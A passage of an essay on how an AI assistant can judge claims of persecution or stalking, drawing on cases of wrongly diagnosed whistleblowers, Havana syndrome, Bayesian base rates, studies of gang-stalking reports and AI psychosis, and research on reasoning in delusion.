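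The first psychiatrist to call Mollath seriously ill had never met him and relied on his wife's description. Klaus Leipziger, the court's expert, diagnosed a "paranoid system of thought" in 2005 from the court's papers, after Mollath had twice declined to be examined. In 2006 the court found that Mollath had assaulted his wife and punctured the tyres of people he blamed, acquitted him by reason of insanity, and sent him to a secure hospital. Hans Simmerl talked with him for several hours in 2007 and found no mental disorder. Hans-Ludwig Kröber sided with Leipziger in 2008 without examining Mollath. In 2010 Friedemann Pfäfflin also described a system of delusions, but did not think Mollath was dangerous.

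The bank had investigated his accusations in 2003, three years before the trial. Its auditors concluded that every claim they could check was true, including that his wife had arranged transfers to a Swiss bank for commission. Journalists obtained the audit report and made it public in 2012. In August 2013 a higher court ordered a retrial and his immediate release, after he had spent more than seven years in institutions. Bavaria paid him €600,000 in 2019.

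He was only partly vindicated. The transfers were not illegal in themselves, though the auditors also reported breaches of tax and securities rules. When the bank had asked him for specifics, he replied that he would not do its auditing for it. His letters connected his wife's business to the arms industry and to Rotary club members. At the retrial in 2014, the judges still found that he had assaulted his wife, although they held that there had been no grounds for confining him.

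Leipziger defended himself by saying that delusional disorders are often based on some truth. He is right that a delusion can be true. But the 2006 court had treated the story about the money as a main sign of illness, which would have been much harder if it had seen the audit report. The prosecutors could have asked the bank for that report. An assistant reading Mollath's 106 pages could not, and would have had to judge the account numbers and the claims about the Rotarians separately rather than accept or reject them together.

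### Adrian Schoolcraft

Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York policeman, made a claim much like the nurse's. He said his superiors in a Brooklyn precinct demanded arrest quotas and discouraged or downgraded reports of serious crime, which made the precinct's statistics look better. He had secretly recorded his colleagues and superiors in 2008 and 2009, and in October 2009 he took his evidence to the department's investigators.

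On October 31 he left work early, saying he felt ill. That evening police officers entered his apartment and took him by force to a hospital. They found and removed one recorder but missed a second, which was still running. The officers described him as emotionally disturbed, and the doctors treated his talk of a cover-up in the precinct as possible paranoia. The hospital kept him on a psychiatric ward for six days.

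The department's internal inquiry, which a newspaper published in 2012, found that officers in the precinct had under-reported crime. The city settled his lawsuit for $600,000 in 2015, so no jury decided whether the officers had wanted to silence him or had been worried about him. They may have been worried, since a police psychologist had taken him off armed duty earlier that year.

The hospital could have asked the department's investigators whether Schoolcraft had met them three weeks earlier. They worked for the same department that had just brought him in as a patient, but if they had confirmed the meeting, his claim of a cover-up would have sounded much less like a symptom of illness.

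### Russell Tice

In 2001 Russell Tice, an intelligence analyst, reported that he suspected a colleague of spying for China, partly because of her travel abroad. Counterintelligence staff found nothing to support this. He raised the matter again in 2003, when he was working for a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which then sent him for a psychological evaluation. The psychologist judged him paranoid, the NSA suspended his security clearance, and in 2005 it dismissed him. People often get the order of events wrong, saying that the NSA called him paranoid after he warned that it was spying on Americans, and that newspapers then proved him right.

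In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA had been monitoring some Americans' international calls without warrants, and President Bush confirmed it. Tice then said he had been one of the newspaper's sources. So he was right about the surveillance, but his suspicion of the colleague had brought him to the psychologist, and nobody has publicly confirmed that suspicion. The agency may still have used the evaluation to get rid of a nuisance, as Tice maintains. An outsider in 2003 could not have checked either claim, because all the relevant records were secret.

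An assistant can easily make the same mistake as the people who retell this story. If a user was right about one hidden programme, the assistant has some reason to take their next report seriously, but this does not confirm a separate accusation against a woman in the next office.

### Ernest Hemingway

In late 1960 the novelist Ernest Hemingway told his friend A. E. Hotchner that federal agents were following him, had bugged his house and car, and were opening his post. One night he saw two men working late in a bank in his Idaho town and said they were government auditors going through his account. His friends and doctors correctly thought he was ill. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota treated him for severe depression with electric shocks, and he killed himself in July 1961.

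The FBI released its file on Hemingway in the 1980s. It runs to more than a hundred pages and begins in 1942, when he was organising an amateur spy ring in Cuba. One memo in the file dates from January 1961, when he was a patient at the Mayo Clinic. He had registered under a false name and was worried that the FBI would object, so his psychiatrist asked the FBI for permission to tell him that it didn't.

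Hotchner later came to believe that the surveillance had been real throughout and had helped drive Hemingway to suicide. The FBI file doesn't fully support this. Most of the released pages concern Cuba and Hemingway's politics, and they don't show agents following his car in Idaho or watching him in the bank. Hemingway was right that the FBI took an interest in him, but very possibly wrong about most of what he took to be surveillance.

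In 1960 nobody outside the FBI could have known about its file on Hemingway, but a friend could have known that he had run informants, quarrelled with the FBI's men in Havana and lived in Cuba after Castro's revolution. That history made some government interest plausible. He needed treatment for his depression whether or not the FBI was watching him.

### Diagnosis on purpose

At least some of the people involved in these cases could have made an honest mistake. That explanation is less plausible for the Soviet diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia". Andrei Snezhnevsky, the Soviet Union's most powerful psychiatrist, taught that schizophrenia could develop so slowly that the patient showed no hallucinations or obvious delusions. Doctors could diagnose it from stubbornness, poor social adjustment or "reformist delusions", the conviction that society needed to change. The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya,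 who had demonstrated in Red Square against the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, received the diagnosis and was confined for more than two years.

Pyotr Grigorenko was a Soviet general who campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars. In 1969, a psychiatric commission in Tashkent found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where a second commission examined him within a few months of the first and diagnosed a paranoid illness with reformist ideas. American psychiatrists who examined him a decade later found no such illness.

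Some Soviet psychiatrists probably sincerely believed that only a sick person would give up a career to argue with the state, since nearly everyone they knew kept quiet. Beliefs shared by a person's culture are normally exempt from being called delusions. These psychiatrists applied the exemption in reverse, treating a belief as delusional because few people expressed it, even though others were afraid to. An AI trained on such a country's medical records would learn the diagnosis along with the rest of medicine.

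### Havana syndrome

The claim behind Havana syndrome resembles that of the man with the neighbours, that somebody has aimed a device at a person and made them ill, but the people reporting it are diplomats and spies. In late 2016, Americans posted to Cuba began to describe headaches, dizziness, ringing ears and trouble concentrating. Some first heard a sudden high-pitched noise or felt strong pressure in the head, according to *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* (Silverman, 2026). More than 1,400 people connected with the US government have since reported such episodes, which officials call anomalous health incidents.

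The evidence has conflicted from early on. In 2017 Michael Hoffer, a specialist at the University of Miami, examined some of the patients and identified injuries like those from bomb blasts, although nothing had hit them. In 2022 an intelligence panel said that pulsed electromagnetic energy from an external source could "plausibly" explain some episodes (Lillis, *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*). A year later the intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. Crawford (2024) quotes and disputes that finding in *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents*. The panel and the agencies could both be right, because a weapon can be physically possible without anyone having used it.

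In 2024, researchers at the National Institutes of Health compared patients with healthy people and found no significant sign of brain injury on MRI scans. They stressed that the symptoms were real and could be disabling. In January 2025, the intelligence agencies again thought foreign involvement very unlikely, but Silverman notes that two of them were more open to it, with low confidence. Lillis adds that officials had by then attributed the vast majority of cases to other causes. The government had also secretly spent more than $10 million on a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts.

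By then the dispute had become political as well as medical. In December 2024, Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee had said they were "convinced" that foreign actors were responsible. Democrats on the committee replied that their colleagues had "uncovered no new evidence" of this, according to The Hill's *Intel Republicans find adversaries likely behind AHI attacks, triggering blowback*.

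The official position changed in 2026. In June Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, withdrew the assessments of 2023 and 2025. Her office said they had left out relevant intelligence and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. Rick Crawford, who now chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called the withdrawal "huge news" for the victims (*Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard’s Recall*, 2026). In July the Pentagon paid its first compensation, nearly $3 million, and renamed its team for these incidents "Directed Energy Bio-Effects" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon disburses Havana Syndrome compensation, rebrands team focused on ‘Directed Energy Bio-Effects’*, 2026). The new name implies a cause that no agency has established. By October Walter Reed, a military hospital near Washington, was reportedly treating at least six new patients with suspected Havana syndrome,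 some of them senior officials (Marschner, *Un mal mystérieux frappe de nouveaux responsables américains*, 2026).

On December 8 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) released a report accusing the CIA and some NIH researchers of interfering with the medical findings and covering up the interference. Scribner (2026) reports in *"Ray guns," Salem witch trials and a mocking happy hour* that the committee's investigators conducted 74 interviews and read about 45,000 pages. One CIA official told them he had thought the victims were suffering from mass hysteria, as at the Salem witch trials. An officer testified that colleagues had planned a "happy hour" where they would pretend to have the symptoms. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed some of the findings but accepted that officers had been mistreated. The NIH director announced an investigation of the agency's studies.

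The report does not determine what caused the incidents or whether a foreign government was involved. Its allegations, if they are correct, make the NIH study weaker evidence that the patients had no brain injuries. Scribner also mentions that some patients had their NIH evaluation more than 1,400 days after their symptoms began, which weakens that evidence too. But neither point is evidence that a weapon was used. Officials can reach a correct conclusion dishonestly, just as the jealous husband reached one from the towels.

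Mass hysteria was a reasonable hypothesis, because real symptoms can spread through a worried group without any device, but mocking the patients did not test it. If the committee's witnesses are right, some officers also had trouble getting treatment, which they needed whatever the cause of their illness.

An assistant whose knowledge ends in January 2026 would present the 2025 assessment as the government's current view. One that searched the web would learn about the withdrawal, but might then overcorrect and tell a frightened diplomat that the government now acknowledges the attacks, which it has not done. The device cost the US government more than $10 million, so its existence is weak evidence that the other man's neighbours have one.

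### What the vindicated people had

Mitchell, Mollath and Schoolcraft all named people and organisations, and each accused somebody who had a motive to discredit them. Each also had something besides a feeling of persecution. Mitchell had recognised a name in a newspaper, Mollath had bank papers, and Schoolcraft had hours of tape. Most of these features would also fit people who are wrong, so they would make a poor checklist. Members of the online gang-stalking groups make recordings and name people too, and a persecutory belief nearly always includes an enemy with a motive.

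The more useful similarity is that someone who completely distrusted the person could still have checked part of the claim. They could have checked whether McCord worked for the campaign. The bank's auditors could look up the transfers whatever they thought of Mollath, and the police inquiry could compare crime reports with victims' accounts.

Psychiatrists rightly value information from people who know the patient, but in these cases the informants were Mitchell's husband, Mollath's estranged wife and Schoolcraft's superiors, who all had a stake in whether the claims were believed. An assistant that could call a relative or an employer would first have to consider whether that person was part of the dispute.

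None of the three was an ideal witness. Mitchell drank, Mollath wrote confused letters, and Schoolcraft had been under stress for months. These were reasons to check their claims, but they did not make the claims false. The historian Garrett Graff thinks people ignored Mitchell largely because of the misogyny of the time, which would make her treatment a testimonial injustice (believing a speaker less than the evidence warrants because of prejudice about who they are).

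### The people nobody writes about

Stories like these prove that true claims are sometimes dismissed as delusions, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because vindicated people are much easier to remember. Journalists write about the man whose bank really was moving money, but rarely about a man who was wrong about his bank, unless he hurts somebody.

Suppose psychiatrists judge 1,000 people to be deluded, and 10 of those people are right (these numbers are invented). Reporters publicise six of the 10 cases and only one of the other 990. Someone who follows the news will read seven stories, six of which end in vindication, and may conclude that psychiatrists are usually wrong, when they are wrong in only 1% of cases. If 100 of the 1,000 had been right and reporters had covered them at the same rates, the reader would have seen about 60 vindications and perhaps one failure.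 Vindication would look normal either way, even though the second scenario has ten times as many mistaken diagnoses. A language model trained on the same newspapers and books can reproduce the same bias.

Some people wrongly called deluded are never found to have been right. If the officers had found Schoolcraft's second recorder, or if the bank had never audited itself, a true complaint might still be in a medical file as a symptom. Nobody counts these people either, because a file that wrongly calls someone deluded reads the same as a correct one.

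This also limits what we can learn from the recordings and documents. They are common among people who were vindicated partly because they made vindication possible. A nurse who is right about her hospital but has never copied a page would not appear in a collection like this one.

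## How likely a claim is before the details are weighed

To judge the next complaint like Mollath's, an assistant needs a base rate, which is how common something is in a stated group, before considering the evidence in the individual case. A vivid story, such as one about a grey car that turns up on three evenings, makes base rates easy to forget.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines a base rate with evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

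posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of 20%.

Suppose a woman in England tells an AI assistant that a man has been stalking her this year. The Office for National Statistics (2024) estimates that 4% of women aged 16 and over in England and Wales experienced stalking in the year to March 2024, so the prior odds are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Suppose also (these numbers are invented) that half of women with a stalker would tell an assistant so, and that one in 200 women without one would say the same because of a coincidence, a delusion or a lie. The likelihood ratio for her message is then 0.5 / 0.005, or 100. The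 posterior odds are 100 to 24, a probability of about 81%.

Suppose she writes instead that an organised network of strangers is stalking her. If this happens to one woman in 100,000 (also an invented figure) and she is as reliable as before, so that the likelihood ratio is still 100, the posterior odds are about 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.1%. The assistant should probably believe her first message and doubt her second, because stalkers are much more common than organised networks of them, if such networks exist.

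Further evidence multiplies the odds again. If her sister has also seen the strangers, and that is 20 times as likely if the network exists as if it doesn't, the probability rises from 0.1% to about 2%. The same evidence about a single stalker would raise 81% to nearly 99%. But if the sister is only repeating what the woman told her, the assistant would be counting the woman's report twice.

An assistant rarely knows any of these numbers well, and a wrong guess for one of them can change the answer tenfold. The rule is still useful because it shows which numbers matter. In particular, an assistant has to consider how often people make such a claim when it's false, as well as how often the thing they describe actually happens.

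### Unlikely reports and good witnesses

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made much the same comparison, without the arithmetic, in his 1748 essay "Of Miracles". He argued that a wise person compares how unlikely the event is with how unlikely it is that the witnesses are lying or mistaken, and rejects the less likely of the two. He thought no testimony had ever been good enough to establish a miracle, but that testimony could in principle establish a very improbable event. He said he would believe that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600 if writers in every language agreed that it had and travellers kept bringing the same story home from abroad.

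Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. He thought the prince "reasoned justly", since it should take very strong testimony to convince a man of something so unlike anything he has seen. But the prince was wrong, because he judged how likely frost was from the climate he lived in. A model can make the same mistake about events after its knowledge cutoff.

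Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had Bayes's essay published after Bayes's death, objected in 1767 that people believe very improbable reports every day and are right to. One of his examples was a newspaper's report of a lottery result. Suppose there are a million tickets and the paper prints the right number 99% of the time. Before anyone opens the paper, the odds against any particular ticket are 999,999 to 1. But if the paper makes a mistake, it could print any of the other numbers, so the chance that it prints a particular losing number is only about one in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, which offsets the long odds against the ticket and makes the posterior odds 99 to 1 that the printed number won.

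The improbability doesn't cancel out for most claims of persecution, because false ones tend to repeat the same stories. Police, neighbours and hidden microphones are common in delusions, so a false report of signals through a bedroom wall is not very surprising. Suppose instead that the nurse writes that six patients died on her ward in March and that the hospital published a figure of two. This is more like a lottery number, since a delusion would be unlikely to produce those exact figures if the records didn't contain them. A misread table could easily produce them, though, so they are much stronger evidence against delusion than against error.

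### Stalking, real and imagined

Being followed is a typical subject of delusions, but it is also a fairly common experience. ONS estimates that 20.2% of women and 8.7% of men in England and Wales have been stalked since they were 16. American figures are lower. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Stalking Victimization, 2019* estimates that 1.3% of people aged 16 or over, or 3.4 million people, were stalked that year. Definitions probably explain much of the gap, as some American surveys count only victims who felt afraid. According to the full version of the report, about 394,000 people had their whereabouts tracked with an electronic device or app, so "He has put a tracker on my phone" is an ordinary complaint, even if it resembles a symptom. Milder trouble is more common still, and ONS estimates that 10.0% of people in England and Wales experienced some form of harassment in the year to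 March 2026.

Only 29% of the American victims told the police, so if a woman says she has not reported her stalker, an assistant would be wrong to take that as a sign that she is imagining him.

In *Characteristics of False Stalking Reports*, Sheridan and Blaauw (2004) studied stalking reports from people who had contacted two charities, and judged 11.5% of the reports false (19% in the British sample and 9% in the Dutch one). They attributed 70% of the false reports to delusions, or about 8% of all the reports. They found no one who had invented a stalker for money or a similar advantage. They advised treating every such estimate with "extreme caution", since the rate depends on the sample and on how researchers define stalking.

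*Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)* (Sheridan and James, 2015) used an anonymous online questionnaire to compare people who reported being stalked by a group with people who reported a single stalker. Of 1,040 respondents who met research definitions of stalking, 128 (12.3%) reported a group. The researchers judged all 128 of these reports likely to be delusional, compared with five (3.9%) of 128 randomly chosen reports of a single stalker.

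This is strong evidence that most such reports are false, but it can't show that all of them are. The questionnaire was anonymous, so the researchers had only written answers to judge from and could not check them by visiting a street or calling the police. Lange, Houran and colleagues (2020), in *Haunted people syndrome revisited*, reanalysed the answers and listed reasons for thinking the reports of group stalking were delusional. The respondents had symptoms of depression and trauma and difficulties at work and in their social lives. They usually could not name a leader, and they generally had no evidence of who was responsible. In ordinary stalking, about 80% of victims know who the stalker is. Being unable to name a leader is a reasonable ground for suspicion, though someone followed by a competent team of strangers would also have trouble naming its leader. The symptoms are a weaker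 ground, because real stalking also causes depression and trauma.

Even if the researchers were right that none of the 128 reports was true, the sample is small enough that up to about 2.3% of reports from similar people could be true.

Some groups have done this. In 2019, eBay employees, including the company's senior director of security, set out to frighten Ina and David Steiner, a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter had criticised eBay. They sent the couple live cockroaches, a funeral wreath and a bloody pig mask, then flew across the country and followed them by car. Seven people pleaded guilty. If the Steiners had described this to an AI assistant before the police traced the culprits, the assistant would have had good statistical reasons to think they were deluded.

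The definition of a group also matters. Researchers generally set the minimum at three people, so a woman who says that her former husband and his two brothers take turns outside her house is reporting a group. Her claim is very different from a claim about a worldwide network, and an assistant should not give both the same prior.

Sheridan, James and Roth (2020), in *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)*, estimated that 0.66% of women and 0.17% of men in Western countries may at some point feel that a group is stalking them. The estimate is rough, and it doesn't match the figures they use to explain it. They say that about 12% of stalking reports involve a group and that at least 8% of women and 2% of men report stalking, which would give about 1% and 0.24%. Either estimate would mean that many thousands of people in a large country sincerely believe this.

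### How many users are unwell

The best-known figures for AI users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

Like a doctor screening for a rare disease, a program that looks for these users can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 0.07% of users are ill, and the program flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity). In a million users, 700 are ill, and the program flags 630 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,300 who are well, which is 9,993 people. Of its 10,623 flags, 630 are right, or about 6%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% cuts the wrong flags to about 999, and then about 39% of flags are right.

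The odds form gives the same result. The prior odds are about 1 to 1,428, and a flag from the first program has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%), so the odds after a flag are still only about 1 to 16. If a psychiatric clinic ran the same program on 1,000 patients, half of them psychotic, it would produce 450 correct flags and five wrong ones, so almost 99% would be right. A company that tested its program in the clinic would greatly overestimate how often its flags are right when used on the public.

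OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote, describing a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that are flagged. In the example above, precision is 6% and recall is 90%. To get useful recall, the company says, "we have to tolerate some false positives". How many it should tolerate depends on how much harm false positives do compared with missed cases.

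The same weakness affects the 0.07%, because OpenAI had to detect the signs to count them. A detector with a specificity of 99.93% would flag 700 users in a million even if none of them were ill. OpenAI calls the figure an initial estimate and warns that small differences in measurement can change it considerably. The figure could also be too low, because OpenAI treats isolated delusions as less severe than psychosis or mania. A man who calmly describes signals from next door, and is otherwise well, may not count as an emergency. He would probably be diagnosed with delusional disorder, which the DSM says has a lifetime prevalence of around 0.2%.

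Even a correct flag would not show whether the nurse is right about the missing deaths. Some people whom a program wrongly flags will have said nothing false, such as a novelist drafting a paranoid character or a woman asking for advice about her brother's delusions.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study of hospital records that Zachary Bergson and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* that October. It covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them (0.013%, or about one in 7,700) as having AI psychosis, which they defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use.

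The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes a search of patient records for words such as "ChatGPT". The researchers discarded records that turned out to be about something else or had no main diagnosis involving psychosis. Three raters then read the notes. This left 73 patients: the 28, another 17 whose dealings with AI had been neutral, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. Counting every psychotic patient who talks about AI as harmed by chatbots would therefore have more than doubled the true number.

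The 0.013% figure is probably too low, because a patient's notes mention ChatGPT only if somebody brought it up. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that psychiatrists "should start assessing how much and how people are using AI", which suggests many haven't been asking. The figure also isn't the risk to an ordinary user, since everyone in the study was already receiving mental health care and many may never have used a chatbot.

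Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without documented use of it. We can't calculate a first-episode patient's chance of AI psychosis from these figures without knowing how many such patients used chatbots without coming to harm. The 61% also comes from only 17 people at one hospital, and the raters used a scale that nobody has clinically validated. The finding is still important for an assistant, because people in a first episode often have no diagnosis to mention, and an assistant that waits for users to say they have a psychotic illness would miss many of them.

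The raters also sorted the cases by the chatbot's role, using the four that Torous described to the Harvard Gazette. The chatbot was an "amplifier" in 64% of cases, worsening symptoms the patient already had, and the object of the delusion in 21%. It was rarely a "catalyst" that set off psychosis in someone with no history of it. Torous considers this the truest form of AI psychosis and the hardest to prove.

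### Which group does the user belong to?

A base rate describes a group, and each person belongs to many groups. The English logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen who move to Madeira suffer from the move, but that nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there benefit. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so he will probably suffer if judged by the first group and benefit if judged by the second. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

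Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but the narrowest groups usually have no statistics. Nobody has counted English tuberculosis patients in Madeira, or auditors who reported a fraud and then said that a car was following them.

The rates above vary with where researchers looked. About 8% of the people who contacted the two charities appeared to have a delusion. Stalking Risk Profile's *Great article on 'gang stalking' in the New York Times* says that possibly a quarter of the queries to its website come from people who are clearly unwell and believe that an organised group is stalking them. No published figure covers people who tell an AI assistant that someone is following them. The rate could be higher than at a charity, since an assistant is available at any hour and doesn't stop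 responding to people who have contacted it before. Groups also change over time, as amateur mathematicians have since gaining access to AI that can prove theorems.

Employees who report misconduct, such as an auditor who reports fraud, commonly have trouble at work. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 44% of the employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 22% in 2013. Jaeger, writing on the legal website JD Supra, gives the worldwide figure as 46% in both the 2020 and the 2023 surveys. If the nurse writes that her manager has cut her shifts since she asked about the deaths, an assistant that takes this for a persecutory delusion is comparing her with the wrong group, because nearly half of the people who report misconduct say they were retaliated against.

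The surveys behind these percentages measure retaliation as employees perceive it, as the organisation's *State of Ethics Compliance in Workplace* (2021) makes clear, so a man who wrongly believes that his colleagues are plotting against him would count as a victim. The same report mentions that the organisation updated its measures in 2017, so some of the apparent doubling since 2013 may come from the change of method. But the surveys also miss people, because employees who fear retaliation often don't report anything and so can't be counted among those who suffered for reporting. The organisation's summary *The State of Speak-Up Culture* (2023) calls the threat of retaliation a major barrier to reporting.

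Employers who retaliate usually do so in more ordinary ways than having someone followed. Some have hired people to follow staff they considered troublesome, but no survey shows how often. Suppose it happens to one in 1,000 people who report serious misconduct. That is a hundred times the rate assumed in the earlier example for organised groups following women in general. The likelihood ratios here are also invented.

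| What the user reports | Probability before the message | Likelihood ratio | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman says one person is stalking her | 4% (ONS) | 100 | 81% |
| A woman says an organised network is stalking her | 0.001% | 100 | 0.1% |
| A nurse who has reported misconduct says her employer is having her followed | 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| The same nurse, if frightened people make more mistakes about cars | 0.1% | 25 | 2% |

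The last row accounts for the effect of reporting misconduct on both numbers. Someone is more likely to be following her, but she is also more likely to notice an innocent car and think it is following her. If one in 50 people in her position would make that mistake, rather than one in 200, the likelihood ratio falls from 100 to 25. She is still far more likely to be right than the woman with the network, but on these numbers the car probably belongs to a neighbour.

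An assistant also has only her word that she is a nurse and has reported misconduct. If she has a delusion, the report to the hospital could be part of it, and then she doesn't belong to the group. A psychiatrist could ask to see a staff badge. An assistant could reasonably use odds somewhere between those of the two groups until it sees evidence such as the emails in which she first raised the question.

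### Conspiracy theories as a class

Philosophers have had a similar argument about conspiracy theories. Generalists think such theories deserve suspicion as a class, before anyone looks at the evidence for a particular one. Particularists think each theory should be judged on its own evidence. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor introduced these names in 2010, but the dispute is older.

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that wars, slumps and shortages happen because powerful people planned them. He objected that plans rarely work out as intended. In 1995 the philosopher Charles Pigden replied that hardly anyone believes *everything* is the result of a conspiracy, and that refuting this belief shows nothing about particular plots. Many conspiracies have succeeded, and anyone who refused on principle to believe in them would have to reject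 the established account of Watergate.

Brian Keeley made a more careful case for suspicion in 1999. He accepted that some conspiracy theories are true, but argued that those that persist have to implicate more and more people. When journalists find nothing, the believer concludes that the journalists are involved, and then the courts and the scientists. Eventually the believer has to distrust so many people and institutions that he has little reason left to believe anything. Keeley's argument is convincing for old theories that many people have investigated. It doesn't apply to the nurse's theory, because nobody has investigated it yet.

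Some of the disagreement is about what "conspiracy theory" means. Quassim Cassam, a British philosopher and a generalist, argued in *Conspiracy Theories* (2019) that the theories people usually have in mind are speculative, amateurish and function as political propaganda. The particularist M R. X. Dentith uses the term for any explanation that gives a conspiracy as a main cause. By Dentith's definition, the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a conspiracy theory, since nineteen hijackers and their leaders plotted in secret. The nurse's claim is one too, but accusing several people of hiding something would not be enough to make it one by Cassam's definition. The base rate of true theories is low under Cassam's definition largely because of how he defines the term, while Dentith's definition covers such a mix of theories that their base rate would be almost useless.

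The particularists seem right that an assistant can learn very little from the label. But they still need a prior, and an assistant that answers millions of people can't investigate every claim from scratch. It would do better to group claims more narrowly, for example by how many people would have to keep the secret and for how long.

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). If each of N people has a small probability p of exposing the secret in any one year, his formula for the probability that it has come out after t years is:

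L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p at about four in a million from three real conspiracies that were exposed. He calculated that a faked moon landing involving some 411,000 people would very probably have come out within four years. His value for p is shaky because it comes only from secrets that got out, and a hospital clerk may be more or less discreet than a spy. But the number of people involved has such a large effect that even a poor estimate is informative. In 38% of the fifty accounts that Sheridan and colleagues collected from the internet, the writers said they were being stalked as part of a global phenomenon. If that took 100,000 people, the formula gives about a 96% chance of exposure within ten years. For twenty hospital staff hiding deaths for three years, it gives about one chance in 4,000, so the lack of other witnesses coming forward is almost no evidence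 against the nurse's claim.

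## What the way a belief is told can reveal

An assistant can take its starting odds from base rates, then adjust them based on how a message is worded. A careful reader can often tell from the text alone whether the reasons given for a claim are good, however strange or ordinary the claim is. But a sign of delusion is only useful if deluded people show it more often than people who are right.

### Signs a reader can look for

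A physically impossible claim is the strongest sign of delusion, because it cannot be literally true. In a sample conversation that OpenAI published, a user writes that aircraft are targeting them and adds, "They are stealing my thoughts, inserting new ones I don't want." The model replies that no aircraft can do this, but accepts that the user may have seen something unexplained in the sky. That distinction seems right, because the claim about inserted thoughts is false and makes the user a less reliable witness, but somebody may still be flying a drone over the house. A reader also has to rule out figures of speech, since many healthy people say that someone has got inside their head.

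Another sign is that the user treats trivial events as messages. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe someone who notices the colours of the doors along a street and decides they are a secret message from an unknown organisation. On one theory, the brain in early schizophrenia gives too much weight to small surprises that it would normally ignore, so a random event seems important and in need of an explanation. The doors would be the same colours if the organisation didn't exist, so they are no evidence for it.

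Some plots grow to explain away every objection, and Keeley argued that a conspiracy theory must grow this way to last. For example, if a landlord finds no transmitter, the man with the neighbours may decide that the landlord is involved, despite never having seen the landlord do anything suspicious. A long conversation helps the AI notice this pattern, because it records when and why the user added each person to the plot.

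An assistant can also ask what would change the user's mind. Clinicians using the Maudsley Assessment of Delusions Schedule, an interview, similarly ask patients whether they could be mistaken and how they would react to hypothetical contrary evidence. If a user says that nothing could change their mind, or that "they" would fake every test, the belief is probably fixed. One answer isn't conclusive, though, because conviction in a delusion can rise and fall, as Bortolotti and Miyazono note.

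A belief that forms suddenly in someone who has slept little suggests illness, because psychosis and mania can develop within days and lost sleep can be a cause or a symptom of either. For example, a user might write that they have been awake since Sunday and now see how everything fits together. Healthy people also have sudden insights, but seldom after several nights without sleep.

Finally, the user's reasons may be irrelevant to the claim, as with the jealous husband and the towels. A reader can notice this without knowing anything else about the marriage. This is probably the most useful sign for an assistant, since people who want to be believed usually give their reasons.

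### Beads, mermaids and hasty conclusions

Psychologists have tried for decades to find out whether people with delusions reason differently. Their best-known experiment is the beads task. The experimenter shows a participant two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue, the other with 15 red and 85 blue, and then hides them. The participant sees beads one at a time, supposedly drawn from one of the jars, and decides when they have seen enough to say which jar it is. Researchers call deciding after one or two beads "jumping to conclusions".

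Deciding so early may be reasonable. If the jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead makes the odds 85 to 15 that it came from the mostly red jar. A second red bead raises the odds to (85/15)², or about 32 to 1, so someone who decides then will be right about 97% of the time. A participant who asks for ten beads is being more careful than the problem requires.

*Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 55 studies. Between 48% and 60% of people with psychosis decided after one or two beads, compared with 29% of healthy people and 38% of people with other mental health problems. On average, people with psychosis asked for 1.4 to 1.7 fewer beads. The difference from healthy people was about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.53). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person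 with psychosis would decide sooner than a randomly chosen healthy person about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

A hasty decision is weak evidence that a particular person has psychosis. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.7 to 2.1 (48% and 60% divided by 29%), which would raise a 10% probability of psychosis to between 16% and 19%.

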